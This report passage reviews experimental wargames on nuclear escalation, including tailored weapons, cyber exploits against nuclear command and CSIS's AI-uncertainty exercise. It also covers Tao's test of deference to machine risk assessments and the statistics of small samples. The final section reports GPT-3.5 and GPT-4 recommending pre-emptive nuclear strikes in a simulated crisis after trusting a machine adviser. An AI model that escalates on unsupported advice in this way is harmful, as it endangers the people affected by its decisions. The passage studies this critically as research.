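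The most important design choice in SIGNAL is that using a nuclear weapon costs about as much as using other weapons, with no further penalty. Letchford and colleagues argue that a built-in penalty would have biased players against the behaviour under study. Players could create their own penalties, and some proposed agreements not to use nuclear weapons first or offered to protect another player with theirs. But leaving out the penalty also influences play. A real leader would expect mass death and perhaps the loss of allies, whether or not the other side retaliated, while a SIGNAL player has only two opponents to worry about.

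### A survey and a game give different answers

*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) analysed 425 online games, 209 without tailored weapons and 216 with them. The main outcome was whether anyone used a nuclear weapon of any kind.

They had no real nuclear war to check the results against, so they put the same question to 208 people in a survey experiment. Respondents advised the leader of a fictional state during a crisis in which a rival planned a military base in a nearby country, an unknown attacker launched a cyberattack, and tensions rose to a nuclear threat. They could recommend as many responses as they liked. In the comparison with the game, both states had either only high-yield weapons or both high-yield and tailored weapons. The percentages below are calculated from the regression coefficients that Reddie and Goldblum published.

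| Outcome | High-yield weapons only | Tailored weapons as well |
|---|---|---|
| Games with any nuclear use | 73% | 73% |
| Games with nuclear use before the final round | 61% | 66% |
| Survey respondents who recommended nuclear use | 33% | 64% |
| Survey respondents who ranked nuclear use first | 9% | 15% |

Of these four comparisons, only the one between 33 and 64 per cent is statistically significant, meaning that chance would rarely produce so large a difference. Reddie and Goldblum also analysed the games without their last round, because players who know the game is about to end can attack without fearing retaliation. Without that round, the difference is about five points, which chance could easily produce. In the survey, respondents with tailored weapons were less likely to recommend high-yield ones, so the smaller weapons partly replaced the larger ones. In the game, high-yield use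 fell only slightly, and chance could explain the drop.

Accounts of these results differ in emphasis. Goldblum and Reddie report "some support" for the theory that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely. Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta (2023), in *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories*, report no statistically significant difference within the game. Both accounts are accurate, but the support comes almost entirely from the survey. The game data fit anything from a fall to a rise of roughly eight percentage points in nuclear use, so they do not prove that tailored weapons are harmless either.

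The difference between the two methods' results is too large to be due to chance. An effect as strong as the survey's would have raised nuclear use in the game from 73 to about 91 per cent, an increase that would have been easy to detect in 425 games.

One explanation is that the game has opponents. Reddie, Booth and colleagues note that people answering a survey face few consequences and tend to describe their ideals more than their likely behaviour. In SIGNAL, Green knows that Purple holds the same small weapons and can strike back on its next turn, which may make using these weapons less attractive in play than on a list. The respondents' rankings fit this explanation, since playing a card in the game is closer to ranking an option first than to including it in a long list. Tailored weapons made respondents much more likely to include a nuclear strike among their recommendations, but the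 effect was weaker, and no longer statistically significant, for the option they ranked first.

The list itself may have exaggerated the effect. Respondents with tailored weapons could choose from three kinds of nuclear strike instead of one, and could pick several. Someone who ticks boxes freely is more likely to tick at least one nuclear box when there are three, even if they are no more willing to start a nuclear war.

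The game may also have obscured an effect. If players face few moral or political obstacles to using a high-yield weapon, a smaller one can do little to lower the obstacles central to the critics' argument. Reinhardt and colleagues suggest instead that having nuclear weapons at all may matter more than having a particular kind, or that the result arose because the two rivals had equal arsenals.

The game is a better guide than the survey if the gap between their results comes from playing against opponents, but it is a poor test of the critics' argument if the gap comes from the game's light penalty for nuclear use. Comparing the two cannot show which explanation is right, because the survey and the game also differed in length, incentives and participants, much as RAND's two Cold War games did. Researchers could find out by giving SIGNAL a heavy penalty for nuclear use, or by replacing the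 opponents with a fixed script, and changing nothing else. Reddie and Goldblum call for further work on such design effects, including whether different goals or team decisions would change the results. None of this work tested AI, but Reddie (2024) lists play between humans and machines among the extensions of the method.

### How much a few dozen games can show

SIGNAL had hundreds of games and an outcome that occurred in most of them. Many wargames have neither advantage. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports that most of the self-described analytic wargames it reviewed had too few control games and did not adequately measure statistical significance.

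Suppose forty cabinets play the Aldrian crisis and ten scatter their bombers. The observed share, *p*, is 0.25. Its standard error, which measures how far such a share typically falls from the true rate, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of cabinets. Here it is √(0.25 × 0.75/40), or about 0.07. The usual 95 per cent range extends about two standard errors each way, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 12 and 38 per cent. Halving that range would take 160 cabinets, four times as many, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of *n*.

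The standard error formula is misleading when no cabinet launches a nuclear weapon. The estimate of *p* is then zero and so is the standard error, which wrongly implies certainty that launches never occur. It is better to calculate how high the true rate could be without making the result very surprising. If each game has a probability *p* of going nuclear, the chance that *n* games all avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*. After 28 games without nuclear use, the true rate could therefore still be near 11 per cent, or one crisis in nine. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent would take 300 games without a launch.

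Comparing two versions of a game is harder still, because both shares are uncertain. When the rates are near one half, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.5/*n*), with *n* players in each version. Researchers usually want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the conventional 5 per cent threshold, which requires the difference to be about 2.8 standard errors. With 15 players in each version, 2.8 × √(0.5/15) is about 0.5, so the study can reliably detect only a difference of at least about 50 percentage points, such as a rise from 25 to 75 per cent. On the same assumptions, SIGNAL's 425 games, if split evenly between two versions, could reliably detect a difference of about 14 points.

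Measuring rare events requires far larger samples. If a machine adviser doubled the risk of nuclear use from 1 to 2 per cent, researchers would need about 2,300 cabinets in each version of the game to detect the increase reliably. With five players per cabinet, that is about 23,000 players across both versions.

Small studies can also mislead when they find a significant difference. With 15 players in each group, a difference must be at least about 40 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the real difference is 10 points, any significant result in the right direction will overstate it about fourfold or more. A striking result from a small game is therefore a good reason to repeat the game, but it does not reliably show how large the effect is.

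### Players who influence each other

These calculations assume that each observation is independent, but answers from players on the same team are not. Suppose twenty cabinets of five play the crisis, and each player then says privately whether Aldria should strike first. The researchers have 100 answers, but the five people in each cabinet have heard the same arguments, and one forceful defence minister may have persuaded the other four.

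Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of the team and *r* measures how similar teammates' answers are, from 0 (no more similar than strangers' answers) to 1 (complete agreement). If *r* is 0.5, the 100 answers from 20 cabinets of five carry about as much information as 33 independent answers. If *r* is 1, they carry only as much as 20, or one per cabinet.

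Reddie and Goldblum estimated the effect of tailored weapons on nuclear use once by game, with 425 observations, and once by nuclear-armed player, with 850. The estimate was 0.021 both times, equivalent to a 2 per cent rise in the odds, but its standard error fell from 0.218 to 0.154. These figures are what we would expect if each game's outcome was counted twice, once for Green and once for Purple. The estimate looks almost a third more precise without any new evidence. This doesn't change the conclusion here, because the effect is statistically insignificant either way, but the same double counting could make a doubtful effect look significant.

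Repeated choices by one player raise the same problem. If thirty people each make ten decisions, the researchers have 300 decisions from only thirty people, and someone who makes threats in the first round will probably make them in the fifth. Decisions within a game are also linked, since a nuclear strike in round two affects everything afterwards. Separate games can also share players, because people could play SIGNAL more than once.

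League and Dawson compare running one language model a thousand times to weighing a steak repeatedly with the butcher's thumb on the scale. The average becomes very precise, but it still includes the thumb's weight. A thousand runs can measure how that model behaves in that game, but they are not a sample of a thousand different advisers.

The standard precaution is to analyse the data at the level of random assignment. If researchers assigned whole cabinets to conditions, each cabinet counts as one observation, however many people sat in it, so studies with many participants often have far fewer observations. Having people play alone would provide more observations, but governments mostly handle crises in groups, and researchers may want to study the arguments within the group.

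### Starting near the brink and counting smaller steps

Because nuclear use is rare in many games, designers often start the crisis close to it. In the harsher scenario of the International Crisis Wargame, for example, an adversary has already invaded and is preparing its nuclear weapons. Schechter and colleagues wanted nuclear weapons to be relevant to players' decisions, because otherwise their treatments about cyberattacks on nuclear command and control would have had nothing to affect. SIGNAL instead makes nuclear weapons easy to use. Both choices produce more nuclear decisions for the same number of players.

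However, a game that starts at the brink cannot show how often crises get there. Suppose that without a machine adviser, 10 crises in 1,000 reach the brink and 2 of those end in nuclear use. With the adviser, only 4 reach the brink, because the machine clears up misunderstandings early, and 1 of those ends in nuclear use. Researchers who start every game at the brink would see the risk rise from 20 to 25 per cent and conclude that the adviser was dangerous, even though it had halved the overall risk from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Conversely, an adviser that calmed leaders at the brink but brought more crises there could look safe in these games while raising the overall risk.

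Researchers can instead keep an ordinary crisis and measure something more common than nuclear use, such as whether players put nuclear forces on alert or choose predelegation, which means giving lower commanders authority in advance to launch nuclear weapons. If half of all cabinets put forces on alert, a study of ordinary size might show what changes that share.

A substitute measure is useful only if it is linked to the risk of nuclear war, and researchers can't measure that link because they have no nuclear wars to study. Aldria's president sent out the bombers to remove the pressure to strike first. If that reasoning is right, more alerts could reduce the danger, unless they frighten Corvan into attacking. Predelegation gives an enemy less reason to attack the capital by surprise, because the commanders could still retaliate, but it also lets more people start a nuclear war. If a machine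 adviser doubled the rate of alerts or predelegation, researchers would have learned how it affects cabinets' decisions, but not whether it makes war more likely.

Some researchers score the whole crisis on an escalation ladder and compare average scores. This uses more of the data, but an average can hide the games that matter most. Ten games that all stop at rung 4 have the same average as nine that stop at rung 3 and one that reaches rung 13, but only the second set may include a nuclear war.

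Researchers can also measure how fast games escalate. In a preliminary analysis, offered only as an illustration, Reinhardt and colleagues found that SIGNAL games with conflict generally escalated faster when players had tailored weapons, although these weapons made almost no difference to how many games became nuclear. But the analysis leaves out games without conflict, and the weapons may have affected which games had conflict. Random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison once researchers select games by what happened in them.

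Having many measures also makes false alarms more likely. If researchers test ten unrelated measures and the treatment affects none of them, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will appear significant. Reddie and Goldblum tested six characteristics of the players against several kinds of nuclear use. Women were less likely to use nuclear weapons first, and games with more conservative players had less high-yield nuclear use, but neither pattern held for nuclear use overall. These differences may be real or due to chance. Researchers can guard against false alarms by naming one main measure before the first game, though they may pick one that hardly varies.

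## Experiments that vary what players are told about technology

Researchers can give players a page of intelligence about a military technology and change its contents from one group to the next. They use this method because governments do not let them hack nuclear command networks or inspect military AI. Two experimental wargames have worked this way, one about cyberattacks on nuclear command and the other about a rival's AI, and in both the technology existed only in the briefing.

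### A nuclear command that hackers can reach

The International Crisis Wargame is much the larger of the two, with 580 players in 115 teams between 2018 and 2020. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used it in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* to compare three theories about cyberattacks on NC3. The pre-emption theory is that a government that fears losing contact with its nuclear weapons will fire them while it still can. The restraint theory is that the same fear makes leaders cautious. The overconfidence theory is that the danger comes from the attacking side, whose leaders trust their hackers too much and attempt counterforce, meaning attacks meant to destroy or disable the adversary's nuclear forces.

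Teams of four to six players formed the cabinet of "Our State" and chose roles such as head of state and minister of defence. A neighbour, "Other State", has equal forces, including nuclear weapons. In scenario 1, Other State stirs up a revolt in a border region of Our State, declares the region its own and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In scenario 2, Other State has invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and is considering using them first.

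Each team also received two handouts, which varied as part of the experiment. In the first, teams read whether they had an exploit, a way to break into Other State's NC3. Teams with an exploit read that it had "a high probability of success" and would cut off Other State's ability to launch for an unknown length of time. In the second, teams read whether they had a vulnerability. Teams with a vulnerability read, in nearly the same words, that Other State could do this to them. Teams were randomly assigned to one of four groups: only an exploit, only a vulnerability, both, or neither.

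Each team wrote one response plan per scenario. The players described their strategy in their own words, ticked any of sixteen actions on a form, and ranked their objectives. Each player then answered a survey alone. Nobody played Other State, and no umpire decided whether a plan worked. Facilitators worked from a script, which the Hoover Institution has published with the rest of the game's materials.

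This single-move design avoids umpire bias, but players don't face the consequences of their decisions. A cabinet that ordered a nuclear strike never saw the reply. Schneider and her co-authors worried at first that a single move would encourage one-off gestures. They were partly reassured when many plans included conditions ("if Other State does this, then we would do that") and when players said they were saving the exploit for later.

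The players were more varied than in most studies of this kind. Sessions took place online, in Norway, Argentina and Thailand, and at American universities, military colleges and a nuclear weapons laboratory. About 71 per cent of players were American and 73 per cent were men. More than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience, but only 16 per cent had nuclear expertise. The players paid attention to the scenario. In the online version, 97.5 per cent answered questions about it correctly, compared with 73 per cent of people who received the same material as a survey.

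### Nuclear use came from the teams with an exploit

No team used nuclear weapons in scenario 1. Most relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive moves, and a third put their nuclear forces on alert. In scenario 2, 85 per cent of teams planned air attacks and 81 per cent went on nuclear alert, but only 9 per cent used nuclear weapons. One player reported that the rest of the cabinet had "overruled and impeached" them as head of state for pushing to use them.

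| Group | Teams in scenario 1 | On nuclear alert in scenario 1 | Teams in scenario 2 | Used nuclear weapons in scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 27 | 41% | 24 | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 30 | 38% | 26 | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 30 | 28% | 23 | 0% |
| Neither | 28 | 28% | 24 | 0% |

In scenario 2, almost 90 per cent of the teams with an exploit went on alert, and the teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so. In scenario 1, 45 per cent of the teams with only an exploit used it, about twice the share among teams that also had a vulnerability. In scenario 2, these shares rose to 82 per cent and 92 per cent respectively, so fear of a matching attack no longer deterred many teams.

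Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit also planned to hack Other State's NC3 in scenario 2, although their handout ruled it out. Some built their whole strategy around the hack. Schneider and colleagues see this as the clearest sign of overconfidence, because these players must have already been confident in hacking when they came to the game.

However, the form may have encouraged them, because it gave every team a box for a cyberattack on nuclear command, whether or not the team had the means. Players may reasonably assume that an action listed on the form is available. This cannot explain the teams that made the hack central to their written plans, but it may explain some of the others. About a third of the teams meant to lack an exploit behaved as if they had one, which makes the comparison between groups harder to interpret.

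Schneider and colleagues conclude that confidence in an exploit is more dangerous than fear of a vulnerability. In scenario 2, 43 teams discussed counterforce in their written plans. Twenty planned to use the hack alone, nineteen planned to combine it with other attacks, such as air strikes on missile sites, and four planned other attacks without it.

This pattern is partly due to the definition, because disabling an enemy's nuclear command is itself counterforce, and any team that described using the exploit this way automatically counted. The nineteen combined plans are better evidence that a hack tempts governments into wider attacks. But the published count does not separate teams that were given the exploit from teams that invented it, and a team already set on destroying Other State's missiles would naturally add a hack to its plan.

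The handouts also differed slightly. Teams with the exploit were told that it would probably work, while teams with the vulnerability read an intelligence report that Other State thought its exploit would probably work. A careful reader therefore had some reason to take the vulnerability less seriously. And teams told that their exploit had a high probability of success were not obviously overconfident in trusting it. Schneider and her co-authors had not expected so much confidence, and recommend testing other versions of the exploit handout.

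### Checking the results against the group sizes

The percentages for nuclear use correspond to five of the 24 teams with only an exploit and three of the 26 with both. That makes eight teams, although the overall rate of 9 per cent implies nine. If the exploit had no effect, there would be less than a 1 per cent chance that all eight would fall among the 50 teams with an exploit or all among the 47 without one. Even if a ninth team, without an exploit, had used nuclear weapons, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be only about 3 per cent. The link between the exploit and nuclear use is therefore reasonably well supported.

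Its size is much less certain. Five teams out of 24 are compatible with a true rate between about 7 and 42 per cent. The difference between 21 and 11 per cent could easily be due to chance, so the game does not establish that having a vulnerability of one's own makes an exploit less dangerous. For teams with neither the exploit nor the vulnerability, zero out of 24 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 12 per cent.

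The evidence on nuclear alerts is weaker, although it involves many more teams. In scenario 1, about 22 of the 57 teams with an exploit went on alert, compared with about 16 of the 58 without one. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in five. In scenario 2, the published rates imply that roughly 88 per cent of teams with an exploit went on alert, compared with 74 per cent of those without one. Chance would produce that gap about one time in ten.

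The venue may explain some of this second gap. In scenario 2, all 12 teams in Argentina, mostly naval officers, went on alert, compared with nine of the 16 online teams. Two thirds of the Argentine teams had an exploit, but only half of the online teams did. Comparing teams only with others at the same venue would remove the effect of venue, and Schneider and her co-authors have made their data public.

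The evidence that cyber vulnerabilities do not lead to pre-emption is stronger than the evidence that they encourage restraint. No written plan gave fear of a cyber vulnerability as a reason for using nuclear weapons. Three of the 49 teams in the two groups with a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, compared with five of the 48 teams without one. These numbers rule out a large increase in nuclear use, but not an increase of six or seven percentage points.

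The evidence that vulnerabilities restrained nuclear use comes mostly from players' own reports. In the vulnerability-only groups, 60 per cent of players in scenario 1 and 48 per cent in scenario 2 said the vulnerability had restrained their nuclear use. Their behaviour could provide little evidence of this, because teams with neither an exploit nor a vulnerability did not use nuclear weapons either. In scenario 1, the two groups also went on alert at the same rate.

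Some of the restraint players described also came from doubt that their weapons would work. One player who had not used them explained that "we didn't think we'd be able to with their cyber exploit". Leaders who hold back for this reason are not necessarily safer, because they may try to make the weapons work again.

### Launching without the capital

If hackers can cut the link between a president and the missiles, central control becomes a weakness. A government can remove that weakness by no longer requiring the president's order, either by delegating launch authority in advance (predelegation) or by automating the launch. Some teams with vulnerable systems did this.

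In scenario 1, before any invasion of its main territory, one team planned to let lower-level commanders retaliate against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and to inform Other State. Under this plan, a hack that killed nobody could have started a nuclear war. The team was classed as showing restraint because it had not ordered a nuclear attack.

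In scenario 2, a team with only a vulnerability wanted to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". The name "dead hand" comes from an automated Soviet system for launching nuclear weapons. A second team planned to protect its NC3 by disabling it and bringing its forces to "an autonomous level". A third would announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, had authority to retaliate if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. The team put "announce" in quotation marks, so it may have meant this as a bluff.

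Schneider and colleagues say that "many teams" turned to predelegation or even automation, but do not give a number. The form had boxes for nuclear alert and nuclear attack but not for predelegation or automation, so the researchers had to find those choices in the teams' written plans. A team that did not mention launch authority may have kept it with the head of state, or may not have written its decision down.

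The quoted examples show that at least three of the 23 vulnerability-only teams in scenario 2, or 13 per cent, wrote something of this kind. The article does not give the full count, or how often teams without a vulnerability did the same. One player connected the two directly in the survey, writing that the vulnerability had "incentivized devolution and autonomy of nuclear command".

It is also unclear how many of these teams wanted a machine to decide. An "autonomous" missile unit could mean software that launches without people or a colonel who no longer has to call the capital. "Dead hand orders" could be instructions to a computer or to a human crew. The player who wrote of "autonomy" also wanted to move nuclear command from digital to analogue equipment, which suggests that this player did not have AI in mind. The plans more safely show that some players were willing to take the head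 of state out of the launch decision. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* goes further and treats them as evidence that players were willing to take humans out of the loop.

The game also made both choices look less risky than they are. Players knew that a hack could disable their weapons, but the game had only one move and no opponent, so they never faced the consequences of loosening control. For example, if Aldria's cabinet let its missile commanders fire after losing contact with the capital, a storm could cut the communications line in a second turn, and the players would see what their order led to. A follow-up game could include that turn and add separate boxes for predelegation and automated launch, so that researchers could compare how often each group chose each one.

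Despite these gaps, the finding is important because much of the earlier debate had asked whether a vulnerable government would strike first, and the players found another response. That response makes a deliberate first strike less urgent but an accidental launch more likely. Several teams also hoped that announcing it would deter an attack on their NC3, much as players in RAND's 2020 game gave weapons more autonomy to show resolve.

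In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider has since extended the argument to the centres where governments process intelligence. A state that fears being blinded by an attack on a few of these centres may put more forces on alert and delegate more authority, which would raise the risk of an accident. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* contains a similar argument, that a state confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has less reason to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. The plans from the vulnerable teams fit this argument, though the game did not vary anything about AI.

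### A rival with an unknown AI capability

The second experiment, which did concern AI, consisted of two tabletop exercises run in early 2023 by the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. The 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, earlier claims that AI makes crises more dangerous came from literature reviews, invented futures and illustrative games, and nobody had tested them.

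Players advised Green State, which had promised to defend a small ally, Orange State, against a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups, which met in separate rooms. Both groups received the same account of the crisis, the military balance and Green State's objectives, but different intelligence estimates of Purple State's AI. One group knew how capable Purple State's AI was and that it matched their own. The other knew that Purple State used military AI, but not how good it was or how far its leaders relied on it.

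Purple State seemed to respond to what the players did, but CSIS had written all its moves in advance. Game designers call this a 1.5-sided design because it falls between a one-sided game, such as the International Crisis Wargame, and a two-sided game, in which people play both governments. Players still have to think about an adversary that acts, but because every group faces the same one, differences between groups can't come from one having had a more aggressive opponent.

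The scripted crisis escalated over three rounds. The first was a political and military standoff. In the second, Purple State fired cruise missiles at an Orange State airfield and naval base, killing up to 20 of Orange State's personnel and four Green State advisers. In the third, Purple State threatened to use nuclear weapons and launched large conventional strikes that also hit Green State's bomber airfields, early-warning radars and intelligence satellites.

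In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The menu had six options each for diplomatic, informational, military and economic responses, and each option was rated from 1 to 6 for how escalatory it was. In later rounds, players recommended a military response and chose which part of Purple State's military network it should hit: sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or weapons. They also rated the risk their response would create, from 1 for no risk to 6 for a large nuclear attack on civilians.

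A fixed script has a serious drawback in a study of escalation because nothing the players do can calm the crisis. A group that offers talks in round one receives missiles in round two, just like a group that makes threats. By round three, players have twice seen moderation fail. The design can show what people recommend when a rival keeps attacking, but not whether knowing about the rival's AI would have helped them end the crisis early.

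### Five comparisons without a difference, and one with

Knowing about Purple State's AI had no statistically significant effect on players' mix of diplomatic, informational, military and economic responses, or on how escalatory those responses were on average. The groups also did not differ significantly in which part of the network they chose to attack, or in the nuclear risk they perceived in round two or round three.

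The two groups did differ in how forcefully they responded with conventional weapons in round three. Players who knew Purple State's capability favoured limited strikes and hoped to leave it a way out. Those who did not know favoured a larger conventional attack. They argued for "escalating to de-escalate", which meant hitting hard enough to make up for what they didn't know about the rival and to stop the war from growing.

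The players' discussions help explain why knowledge might matter. Players who understood Purple State's AI talked about confusing the software that advised its leaders, to slow the war and give people time to think. Those who did not understand it preferred to destroy weapons, which would help whatever the software could do. Some also worried that cutting Purple State's communications would deprive its algorithms of new information and make bad advice worse.

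CSIS presents the null results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The design cannot support this conclusion, because both groups faced a rival that used AI. If AI made every crisis twice as dangerous, the danger would have risen equally for both groups, and the comparison would still have shown no difference. Testing the claim would require some players to face a rival without military AI. CSIS recommends adding such a group, along with groups that face a stronger rival.

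The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of uncertainty. The group that knew Purple State's capability also knew that the two sides were equal. Players in the other group may have attacked harder because they feared that Purple State was ahead. Researchers could separate this fear from uncertainty itself by telling a third group that Purple State's AI was definitely better than their own.

### What a null result from 29 players can hide

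The CSIS experiment had about fifteen players in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 50 percentage points or more. If knowing about the AI had cut the share of players choosing a military response from 60 to 40 per cent, CSIS would probably have reported no significant difference.

The ratings of nuclear risk have the same problem. If players' ratings typically differ from their group's average by one point on the six-point scale, the study could reliably detect only a gap of about a full point or more between the two groups' averages. One point is the difference between expecting conventional strikes on nuclear forces and expecting a limited nuclear attack. If uncertainty about AI shifted the average rating by half a point, the study would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it.

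With so few players, a null result can mean that the treatment had no effect, that it had a moderate effect the game was too small to detect, or that players paid little attention to one paragraph about AI while missiles were landing on their ally. CSIS concludes that AI is "as likely to play a stabilizing role as it is a destabilizing role", but the games do not provide the evidence of near-zero effects needed to support that conclusion.

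Some published counts suggest that the groups may have differed in round one after all. Players who knew the rival's capability chose the mildest responses, rated 1, ten times, compared with four times in the other group. Responses rated 3 made up 36 per cent of their choices (14), compared with 60 per cent (23) in the other group. CSIS interprets this as a difference in style, in which players who understood Purple State's AI trusted it to notice weak signals while the others probed with stronger ones.

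The gap at level 3 would be statistically significant if those choices were independent, since chance alone would produce it about 3 per cent of the time, but each player made three of them. CSIS could also have singled out any of six levels after seeing the results. The percentages imply about 39 choices, or thirteen players, in each group, which leaves around three of the 29 players unaccounted for. The pattern is worth testing in a new game, with the prediction written down beforehand.

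The statistically significant result in round three needs similar caution. CSIS reported at least six comparisons, which gives about a one-in-four chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. With groups this small, any real effect that is detected also tends to look larger than it is.

CSIS assigned players as individuals, but they also influenced each other by discussing the crisis in their rooms. Two exercises with two rooms each would allow at most four separate discussions. If answers from players in the same room correlated at 0.3, the 29 players would provide about as much information as ten who answered independently. One persuasive player could have produced most of the difference in round three.

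CSIS acknowledges that it had few observations and that the players' age, gender and type of experience could have affected the results. It also warns that experts can fail to anticipate change, and recommends including members of the public and more players from outside the United States. Those steps would make the sample more varied, but running the game with more groups would be the most useful change.

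### Uncertainty about oneself and about the enemy

The results of the two experiments appear at first to conflict. In the International Crisis Wargame, uncertainty seemed to restrain players, and confidence in an exploit was associated with nuclear use. In the CSIS games, players who were more uncertain attacked more forcefully.

The players were uncertain about different things, however. A vulnerable cabinet in the International Crisis Wargame doubted whether its own weapons would work, which is a reason to avoid a fight. Green State's advisers trusted their own forces but did not understand the enemy's, and could use their forces to make up for that gap in understanding. Both results fit the idea that leaders escalate when they trust their own capabilities. But that explanation came after the results, and the CSIS evidence for it comes from a single comparison. An experiment could test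 the explanation by varying both kinds of uncertainty in the same crisis.

The games changed Schneider's view of uncertainty. In the Texas National Security Review podcast interview *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), she recalls expecting uncertainty to be the main route to war and being "kind of baffled" when it slowed players down. She now worries more about technologies that make leaders feel certain, and suspects that AI may be one of them. She mentions Google's chatbot Gemini, which praises her and seems designed to make her confident in its answers. If hackers had corrupted the data behind such a system, a leader could feel certain about a wrong answer.

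Schneider offers this as a subject for future research. Neither experiment could test it, because no player received a machine's advice.

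## Crisis simulations in which people receive machine advice

A leader who receives a machine's advice can trust it too much (automation bias) or discount it more than the evidence warrants (algorithm aversion). Aldria's president makes the first mistake when scattering the bombers because a screen wrongly predicted an attack. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) illustrates the second with the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

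### How to measure trust in a machine

Whether people have made either mistake depends on what the evidence warrants, so researchers need to compare people who receive advice with people who see the same evidence without it. Suppose sixty Aldrian cabinets look at the same harmless satellite pictures. Twenty get nothing else. Another twenty also read a computer's deliberately false estimate that Corvan is about to attack. The last twenty read the same estimate, word for word, attributed to a human analyst.

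Let *N* be the share of cabinets that scatter their bombers with no advice, *M* the share with the machine's advice and *H* the share with the human's. The difference *M* − *N* measures how much the machine's bad estimate increased the share that scattered their bombers, and *M* − *H* shows whether it mattered that the estimate came from a machine. If *N* is 10 per cent and both *M* and *H* are 40 per cent, the cabinets took bad advice, but they would have taken it from a person too. If *H* is 60 per cent instead, the cabinets trusted the machine less than they would have trusted a person, but this algorithm aversion didn't stop its bad advice from misleading many of them.

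The researchers also need versions in which the estimate is right, because ignoring a wrong estimate is good judgement. Even then, they can conclude little about a person from one decision. Someone who always follows a machine that is right nine times in ten will be wrong one time in ten, but may still do better than if they interpreted the pictures themselves.

### A warning that the indicators did not support

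Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* describes an experiment that put 113 people in a position like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. The experiment was part of an undergraduate thesis, which Tao summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion website.

Each participant worked through five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to strike first. One of the more alarming indicators was a sudden near-silence in communications, which could mean a switch to secure channels before an attack. The first four crises were practice, and after each one they learned whether North Korea had launched.

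One of the three groups saw only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, although Tao controlled its content. For one of these groups, the assessments roughly matched what happened in all four practice rounds. For the other, the assessments failed once, with a plainly excessive estimate for a low-risk crisis. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

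| Group | Share that launched a strike | Number of people, calculated from the shares |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| Machine that had been reliable | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| Machine that had failed once | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

If the reliable machine had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large between having it and having no machine only about 3 per cent of the time. The size of the effect is much less certain, and anything from about 5 to 40 percentage points would fit the data.

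The machine changed what people believed as well as what they did. Participants with the reliable machine gave higher estimates of the danger than those without one, even though they could read every indicator themselves. Across all the crises, people tended to launch once their own estimate passed about 61 per cent. The machine's estimate of 67 per cent was just above that level, so anyone who adopted it would probably have launched. An estimate of 50 per cent might have moved people's own estimates almost as much and caused far fewer strikes.

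Some of this may not have been bias. The machine's assessment used the same 25 indicators that the participants saw, so it gave them no new information. But they had only about four seconds per indicator, and a hurried reader might sensibly use a summary from a source that had been right so far. However, four correct assessments are weak grounds for starting a nuclear war. A machine that is right only 70 per cent of the time would still get four in a row right about a quarter of the time.

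### The adviser who was missing

No group in Tao's experiment received the same warning from a human. Tao acknowledges this and notes that a believable human assessment might have swayed people just as much. The experiment measured *M* − *N* (about 23 points), as defined above, but not *M* − *H*. If a human analyst with a perfect record had also led 31 per cent of people to launch, the danger would come from trusting any adviser after a few successes, and excluding machine advice would not remove it.

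Adding the missing group would also take more people than the experiment had. If human advice led 20 per cent to launch, researchers would need about 230 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a launch rate 11 percentage points higher with machine advice.

Another doubt concerns the sample, in which 68 per cent of participants said they had no significant relevant expertise. Only 7 per cent, or about eight people, reported expertise in nuclear security, and 9 per cent had a link to the military. People who had never thought about nuclear warning before may have relied on the machine because they had little other basis for a decision.

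The most hopeful finding is that people who had seen the machine fail once launched at almost the same rate as people with no machine, and Tao recommends that operators train on simulated failures. But the groups were so small that the machine could still have raised or lowered launches by as much as 13 points. The practice failure was also the same kind of mistake as the final one, a high estimate for a crisis that did not look dangerous, so participants had in effect seen the answer. Because the final warning was unsupported, the result also cannot show whether these people had become better at judging the machine or would have ignored a correct warning too.

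### Language models in the participants' place

Tao also gave the survey to two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each of the three conditions. Neither model launched a strike in the final crisis without a machine adviser. With the reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs out of ten and GPT-4 in four. The change in GPT-3.5 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Chance would produce a gap at least as large as GPT-4's about one time in eleven, and ten runs of one model are not equivalent to ten separate respondents.

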